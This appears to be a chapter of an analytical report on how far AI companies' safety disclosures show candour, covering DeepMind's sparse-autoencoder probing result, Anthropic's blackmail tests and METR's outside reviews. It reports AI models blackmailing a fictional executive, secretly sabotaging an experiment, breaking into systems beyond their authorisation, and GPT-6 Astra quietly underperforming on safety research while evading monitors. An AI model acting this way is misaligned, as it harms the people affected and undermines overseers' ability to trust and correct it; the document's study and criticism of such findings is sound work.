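Keeping a new training technique from competitors isn't safety-washing, because a company can be secretive about its inventions and still be open about their dangers. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also recounts a more worrying claim from researchers, that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. If they are right, the comparisons DeepMind does publish will tend to flatter Google. But the researchers said it had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a company that wanted only to outshine its rivals would have released.

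In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team published one of the clearest negative results in AI safety. It concerned sparse autoencoders, a method for working out what happens inside a model. The team and much of its field had spent years on the method.

At each step, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, $x$, which means nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

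$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i \qquad \text{with almost every } f_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary entry that ideally stands for one concept people can understand, $f_i$ is how strongly that concept is present, and $b$ is a constant. If the method worked well, a researcher could look up which concepts a model was using and notice, for instance, that it was planning to deceive someone.

The team tested whether the method helped with a practical job, detecting that a user wants to do harm even when the request comes wrapped in a jailbreak. They compared it with a linear probe, which is about the simplest alternative. A probe has no dictionary. Researchers give it examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it learns one set of weights $w$ and a constant $c$:

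$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + c$$

A high score means the request is probably harmful. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The tests also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The team had expected the autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar prompts because it would rely on a few important concepts rather than accidental patterns.

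The probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't even fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, which a detector could have used to tell them apart instead of their content. The team corrected this and acknowledged that the correction slightly biased the comparison in favour of the probes.

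Smith and colleagues then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority and moved on to other projects. They wrote that the method wasn't useless but that their field had probably over-invested in it. A parallel study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), also found little benefit and noted how few negative results other researchers had published. Its companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, suggests a possible reason. The researchers had "really wanted SAEs to win", and they kept believing promising results until they looked harder for a strong simple method to compare with. A researcher who stopped before making that comparison would have published a success in good faith.

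The DeepMind post is good evidence that the team was honest, because the team criticised its own work and changed its plans as a result. It is weaker evidence about Google, because customers don't choose a chatbot for its sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic, a competitor, had invested heavily in the same method. That same month, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report.

### Models that blackmailed a fictional executive

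In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in a system card that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test. The next month it published a larger study of what it called agentic misalignment, covering 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes a test in which the model worked for an invented company and could read its email. From the messages it learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the person responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left it little choice but to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

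Anthropic released the code, so other people could repeat the experiment. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, includes an adapted version called *Agentic Misalignment*, with the results of a small rerun.

| Model | Company | Blackmail rate in Anthropic's study | Rate in ten later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | Not rerun |
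| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | 60% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | Not rerun |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | Not rerun |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | 0% |

Press reports focused on the top five rows, which made the behaviour look more uniform than it was. GPT-4o, an older model, rarely used blackmail.

Ten runs are too few to settle an exact rate. A model that blackmails 80% of the time would do so in six or fewer of ten runs about 12% of the time, so chance alone could explain the lower figure for GPT-4.1. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 could leak company secrets and faced no threat of replacement, the model leaked in all ten of the later runs, compared with 57% of Anthropic's. Chance can't easily explain that difference, but changes to the adapted code might. The percentages are less reliable than they look, but others were able to reproduce the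 blackmail itself.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result". In FOX Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he argued that blackmail was the only logical response to the situation they had built and that the model was following instructions rather than scheming.

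Sacks was right about the revisions, which one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, had disclosed himself. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, a forum thread, quotes him as writing that he had iterated "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Anthropic also disclosed that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. It called another scenario, in which most models let the executive die, "extremely contrived".

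Because Lynch searched for a scenario that would produce blackmail, the 96% can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But he developed the scenario on Claude, so other companies' models were a fresh test of it, and he was shocked to find that it worked on them too. Models from four other companies blackmailed about 80% of the time or more, which would be unlikely if he had only found a quirk of Claude's.

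A more careful criticism came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming by AI models to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes until one of them, Herb Terrace, studied recordings of his chimp Nim and realised that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs. Summerfield and colleagues mention the blackmail scenario in their survey of the AI research. Because they take the risk of scheming seriously, they ask for control conditions, clearer theories and less language that assumes human motives.

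Anthropic's study included some controls. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 no particular goal, it still blackmailed 86% of the time, so the assigned goal can't have been the main cause.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the study on the ground that it was meant to find which conditions produce dangerous behaviour, not to measure typical behaviour. Similarly, a crash test doesn't measure how often people crash. The post also usefully proposes measuring how long skilled people need to make a model misbehave. Blackmail that an expert can provoke in five minutes is more likely to happen by accident than blackmail that takes hundreds of attempts.

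### What Anthropic did about the blackmail

Anthropic spent much of the next year working on the problem, which a company that wanted only the headlines would not have needed to do, and published an account of it in May 2026. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, although people were starting to use the model as an agent with access to tools. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and to act as AI characters in fiction often do.

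The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A different set of examples, in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well as the best version of this training while using one twenty-eighth as much material.

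Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues also disclosed that Anthropic had trained it on invented scenarios much like them. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models did, so its near-perfect score had made it look safer than it was. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publicise this and could have taken credit for the score without mentioning the training.

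A second follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), gave outsiders more to check by including the transcripts of all its experiments. In one scenario, a model objected to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Several Claude models also interfered without permission, in up to 13 of 20 runs, but they told the team what they had done.

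A competitor's model looked worst, which was convenient for Anthropic. But Lynch and colleagues warned readers not to rank the models, because they had searched for failures and had developed this scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The sample was also small, and 11 cases of sabotage in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

They also cite an event outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library, to make him change his mind after he rejected its code. The attack was coercion and not quite blackmail, but it weakens Sacks's claim that nobody had seen such behaviour in real use.

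### An espionage report with little to check

In November 2025 Anthropic also reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions in each attack.

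Security companies that expose a hacking group normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files that the attackers used. Defenders can search their own systems for these traces, and other researchers can use them to check the company's account. Anthropic published no such indicators and named no victims. Several security researchers complained that they could not verify the attack or how much of it Claude had carried out. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that would crush open models.

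Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omissions. Victims often insist on confidentiality, investigators may still be at work, and the attackers mostly used common tools that leave few distinctive traces. But it could have asked a respected security firm or a government agency to review the evidence and publicly confirm the main claims. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also had to correct its statement that the attackers made thousands of requests per second to say that they made thousands of requests, often several per second. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this error, which made the attack sound hundreds of times faster.

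The report was more than advertising. Anthropic admitted that attackers had used its product against real organisations, and that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its successes to the attackers, for example by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic also banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities. All this makes it unlikely that the story was invented, but it doesn't help anyone judge the figure of 80 to 90% that made the news.

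### OpenAI's rogue agents

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures also concern real events, but here the company's own agents did the damage without anyone asking them to. The best known is the break-in at Hugging Face, after which OpenAI reportedly paused some of its training. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, says that incident brought the subject to public attention.

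On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also set up a process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it published another four, involving financial, medical and government data, which brought the total to 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, yet it had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

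In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI didn't notice the break-in for three months, its monitoring was poor. If it noticed in June and waited to give warning, it left a government unable to protect its citizens' records in the meantime. A useful incident report would therefore give the dates when the event happened and when the company discovered it, told the victim, and told the public. Readers could then tell whether the company needs better monitoring tools or a deadline for giving warning, such as the 72 hours that European data protection law allows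 companies for reporting many breaches to a regulator.

OpenAI also had less choice about some of these disclosures than it might appear, because Hugging Face and the Australian government were victims and either could have gone public. A company that expects a story to come out anyway has a reason to tell it first, whether or not it cares about safety. Disclosing a problem that nobody outside the company could have discovered is better evidence of candour.

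OpenAI turned the Hugging Face break-in into a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra 0%. Companies should respond to incidents in this way. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reason to be cautious about a perfect score on a familiar kind of scenario. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* also warned that models like Astra could evade some of the company's monitoring, at least when testers told them to try.

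### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI published the most damaging finding on 4 November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when they asked it to help with some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as safety research in one version and capabilities research in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

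The comparison is persuasive because the tasks matched. If the cause had been poor ability, Astra should have done equally badly under both descriptions. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the research, which included teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI wrote that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. But Astra didn't disclose its reluctance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during the last stage of training, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

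This is hard to read as marketing. No customer wants a model that quietly does worse work when it disapproves, though one could argue that a model with moral scruples sounds impressive. The finding also undermines OpenAI's Superalignment plan, which relied on AI systems to do most of the safety research, because Astra fell short on that kind of work. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered the gap or forced the company to reveal it. Of the three companies' disclosures, this one probably reflects best on its publisher, though OpenAI had no proven remedy to announce with it.

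### The results nobody sees

Publishing an unwelcome finding is a stronger sign of seriousness when the company does it promptly, gives outsiders the means to check it, stands to lose by it and then acts on it. Few publications meet all four conditions. Outsiders could check Anthropic's blackmail study, and the company later acted on it, but the study embarrassed competitors almost as much as Anthropic. The espionage report came out about two months after Anthropic detected the attack, which is fairly quick, but outsiders could check very little of it. OpenAI's incident reports damaged the company, but several were late.

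Even a long list of such publications can't show what share of its bad news a company releases. Suppose two companies have each published 50 safety studies, 40 with favourable results and 10 with unfavourable ones:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Studies carried out | 50 | 80 |
| Favourable results | 40, all published | 40, all published |
| Unfavourable results | 10, all published | 40, of which 10 published |
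| Public record | 40 favourable, 10 unfavourable | 40 favourable, 10 unfavourable |

Suppose Company A publishes all its bad news, while Company B has much more and suppresses three-quarters of it. The two could look identical from outside, and Company B may even look better if it releases only its mildest failures. Similarly, 19 published incidents could reflect unusually reckless agents, unusually good monitoring or unusual honesty.

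Outsiders know about suppression at Google almost entirely through employees who quarrelled with the company or spoke to reporters. A lack of similar stories about another company is therefore only weak evidence that it suppresses nothing, especially if its exit agreements discourage criticism, as OpenAI's once did.

Medicine faced the same problem with drug trials. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance, so that people could see when a result was missing. AI companies could similarly announce each of their main safety tests before running it, then publish either the result or the reason for withholding it. They would still need to keep some details private, and a researcher exploring a new idea can't always say beforehand what the study will be. But a routine test of a finished model is easy to announce, and a registry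 would make it obvious when a company ran one and then published nothing.

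## Outside evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic

An outsider with access to a company's private records might find results the company chose not to publish. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has come closer to having that access than most outsiders. The Berkeley, California, nonprofit tests what frontier models can do and studies whether people could lose control of them. In October 2025 it was commenting on drafts of a single Anthropic report. A year later, its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's researchers and internal data.

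METR has said it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has received access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The access matters more than the tokens, because METR can't study a company's private data without the company's permission.

### The first reviews

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a catastrophe. The report argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts and answered its follow-up questions.

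METR could therefore compare the two drafts and judge whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts held up. It found the cuts justified on balance. This is useful to readers because they can't see what a company has removed, and it tells them whether someone outside the company thinks there was a good reason.

METR's staff also acknowledged that they had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith. They said their methods would not hold up against a company that was trying to game the review.

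For its March 2026 review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. This time METR had some evidence of its own, including its measurement of the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks the model can complete.

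Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with a list of the differences between the two reviews. Readers could therefore see which objections Anthropic had dealt with. If METR had reviewed only the final version, the report would have looked better than it was when first published.

### A flawed survey and a correct conclusion

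In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automated research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model.

METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. It objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%.

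METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This error probably made little difference by itself. If $n$ people answer a question and none says yes, the highest share of yeses in the wider group that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, and 19 say no while one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" gives an upper limit of 14% on the share of researchers who think it could, and leaving it out gives 15%. The small sample is a much bigger problem than the miscount, because even if one researcher in seven thought the model was good enough, a survey this size could miss all of them. But the miscount shows that Anthropic hadn't checked its summary carefully, and readers with only the summary probably couldn't have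 spotted it.

A further objection was that Anthropic's argument covered what would happen if AI fully automated research, but left out the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal before then, which could also be dangerous.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. But it agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

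A correct conclusion with poor support is still a problem, because the company will use the same method on its next model. If a survey's results are reassuring whether or not the danger is growing, they won't help anyone notice when it does grow. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and measurements that would show earlier that progress had sped up.

Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR saw some of this evidence, but its review did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

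### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it believed the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which also created the risk reports, requires extra precautions once the research is going twice as fast.

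The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

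Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The public version left out this uncertainty, even though the estimate was close enough to the threshold that it could change what Anthropic had to do. Anthropic had a reason to prefer a number below the threshold, though its upcoming stock market listing also gave it a reason to make its research sound fast.

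METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Without METR, the public would probably not have learned that the two versions differed. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, and the comparison still appeared, which counts in the company's favour. But the public had only the more confident version until METR published the comparison on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of these reports, but it had not done so when Mowshowitz assessed the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should do so next time.

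### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

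METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

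Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

The result was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

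The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

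The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic, and 14 points would have been typical, the factor is only about 1.4. METR listed an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

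METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas.

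In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the survey in May. However, the figure doesn't necessarily contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model in which researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments matter equally:

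$$\text{pace of discovery} = \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

If compute stays the same, researchers must get nine times as much done to make discoveries three times as fast. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour. That figure rises to perhaps ten times as the easy ideas run out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study, and she calls the estimate very uncertain.

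She also thinks that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for a doubling. Whether it had depends partly on how to count AI's share. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, short of a doubling. But Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of total progress for which AI is a plausible explanation, and METR's estimate fits that description fairly well.

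The study changed some experts' minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of Lifland's co-authors, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After reading METR's estimate, he and his co-authors all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 a few weeks earlier. He noted that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they set out to find one.

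Anthropic's permission to publish this result is weaker evidence of its candour than it seems. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which an investor might read as good news about a company preparing to list its shares. METR's criticism of the survey in May was less dramatic, but it contained nothing Anthropic could advertise.

### Redactions and a cancelled check

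METR says at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

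Anthropic said it made the cuts because the information could accelerate other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that the cuts left outsiders less able to check METR's work. He defended them by giving the same reason and adding that the missing details had commercial value. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

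That is a reasonable safety argument, because a company that fears an AI race shouldn't publish details that would help others speed up. But a company that cared only about its trade secrets would give the same reason. Both motives call for the same redactions, so outsiders can't use them to tell which one Anthropic had. METR might have helped by judging whether the redactions were justified, as it did in 2025, when it found that on balance they were. In November it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

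Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study, and said he would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if the report couldn't have been released otherwise. He read METR as implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Letting other experts see the evidence would be especially useful because it is so ambiguous. Mowshowitz supported a proposal for Congress to subpoena the information.

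METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders could have used the result to compare Anthropic's stated priorities with how it uses its compute, a comparison nobody could make for OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute.

The cancellation doesn't prove that the result was embarrassing. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, counts as both safety and capabilities, so the two sides might have struggled to agree on a definition. Anthropic also regards compute as commercially sensitive. Given the timing, Anthropic can't have been reacting to a conclusion of METR's, but it already had the data to work out roughly what the answer would be. It could still publish the split itself, or ask an accountant to confirm a range,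 such as "between 5% and 10%", that would tell competitors very little.

METR disclosed two risks to its independence. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Paying METR more wouldn't solve the second risk, because companies would still decide whether to give it access.

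### The terms Anthropic announced in October

On 15 October 2026, while the study was under way, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It said evaluators needed expertise and had to be independent, holding no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. It also said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

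Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture may have trouble meeting the independence standard, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to its business clients. Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's access also raised questions about independent oversight.

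Five days after the announcement, METR published another review under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not alter its conclusions. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report.

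An unused veto still makes a review less informative, because the public never sees the reviews that a company blocks. The reviewers might also have softened their criticism to avoid a veto, although nothing suggests that they did.

| Published | What METR examined | What it could see | What Anthropic withheld or could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Redacted and unredacted drafts; answers to questions | Cut parts of its own report, which METR found justified on balance |
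| March 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report; a draft of Anthropic's internal review | Withheld five passages from the public |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February risk report | The report and some unpublished evidence | Left internal tests and monitoring out of the report |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact METR's review, but did neither |
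| 5 November 2026 | The speed of Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |

The November study only partly met Anthropic's new terms. METR published its conclusions, held no financial stake and could say openly when redactions mattered. But an ordinary Anthropic employee can use powerful models before their release, whereas METR studied only records of them. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

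Anthropic had said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", and readers got the conclusions with only some of the evidence. The redactions are consistent with the announcement, since Anthropic had warned that it would protect information about training. METR started work two months before Anthropic announced the terms, so its next study will be a fairer test of those terms.

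### What makes outside access informative

A bad finding reaches the public only if several things go right. The company has to let the evaluator examine the part of the business where the problem lies. The evaluator has to find it, be independent enough to report it, and have the right to publish it. If these chances are $s$, $f$, $w$ and $p$, then

$$\text{chance that the public finds out} = s \times f \times w \times p$$

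The negligent company in the earlier example would gain 10 in reputation by letting an evaluator in, but expects to lose 20 if every damning finding comes out, so it keeps the evaluator out. If each of the four chances is 90%, the public finds out about 66% of the time, and the expected loss is about 13. That is still more than the gain of 10, so the company still doesn't invite anyone in.

At 80% each, the public finds out only about 41% of the time, and the expected loss is about 8. The negligent company would now gain by inviting the evaluator, so an invitation no longer distinguishes it from a serious one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few modest restrictions, each easy to defend by itself, can together make access nearly useless as a sign that a company is serious.

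A single restriction can prevent an evaluator from answering an important question. After Anthropic cancelled the compute check, METR could not report on compute, however much it saw of everything else. An evaluator should publish its planned questions at the start so that readers can see which ones were later dropped.

Disclosing redactions gives companies some reason not to hide things, because readers become suspicious when important evidence is missing. But readers can't be very suspicious, since a company that is serious about safety also has secrets to protect. It would help if evaluators always said whether they agreed with the reasons for a redaction, and whether the hidden evidence made the danger look greater or smaller. Redactions could also expire, since details of how a company trained a model in 2026 will be much less useful to its competitors in 2028.

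Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would let companies learn from one another's safety methods and bring in people who don't profit from faster development. It would also make it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator, because experts could check the work. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The November study fell well short of her standard, mainly because of what Anthropic removed.

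Outside evaluators' access also needs to affect what the company does. Anthropic revised its reports during METR's March and May reviews, a real but modest effect. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing, the week the November study came out, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubling. When it later declared the threshold met, it relied on its own expectations of future models, so METR may have had little to do with the decision. None of the five reviews gave METR the power to delay a model. A negligent company would have less to fear from a critical review if it could publish the criticism and carry on as before.

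### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has given METR access for narrower purposes. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, it let METR examine GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It also filled in what METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident in its results, but METR again had to take a good deal on trust because the answers came from OpenAI.

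In 2026 METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified the fixes. METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Cotra says anyone who reads METR's report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can, which isn't true of the November study of Anthropic. But it is easier to be open about a past incident than about how a company trains its next model.

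Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. The later study covered the speed of research, which is a more valuable secret than the safety risks covered in the pilot, so this statement doesn't mean that Anthropic had become more secretive by November.

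The research access that Google DeepMind gives the British government's AI Security Institute is more limited than METR's at Anthropic, because access to a model doesn't let outsiders check what the company knows from its internal data. METR found the difference between Anthropic's public and private reports by making that kind of check.

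## Public calls for regulation and private lobbying: Anthropic before its stock market listing

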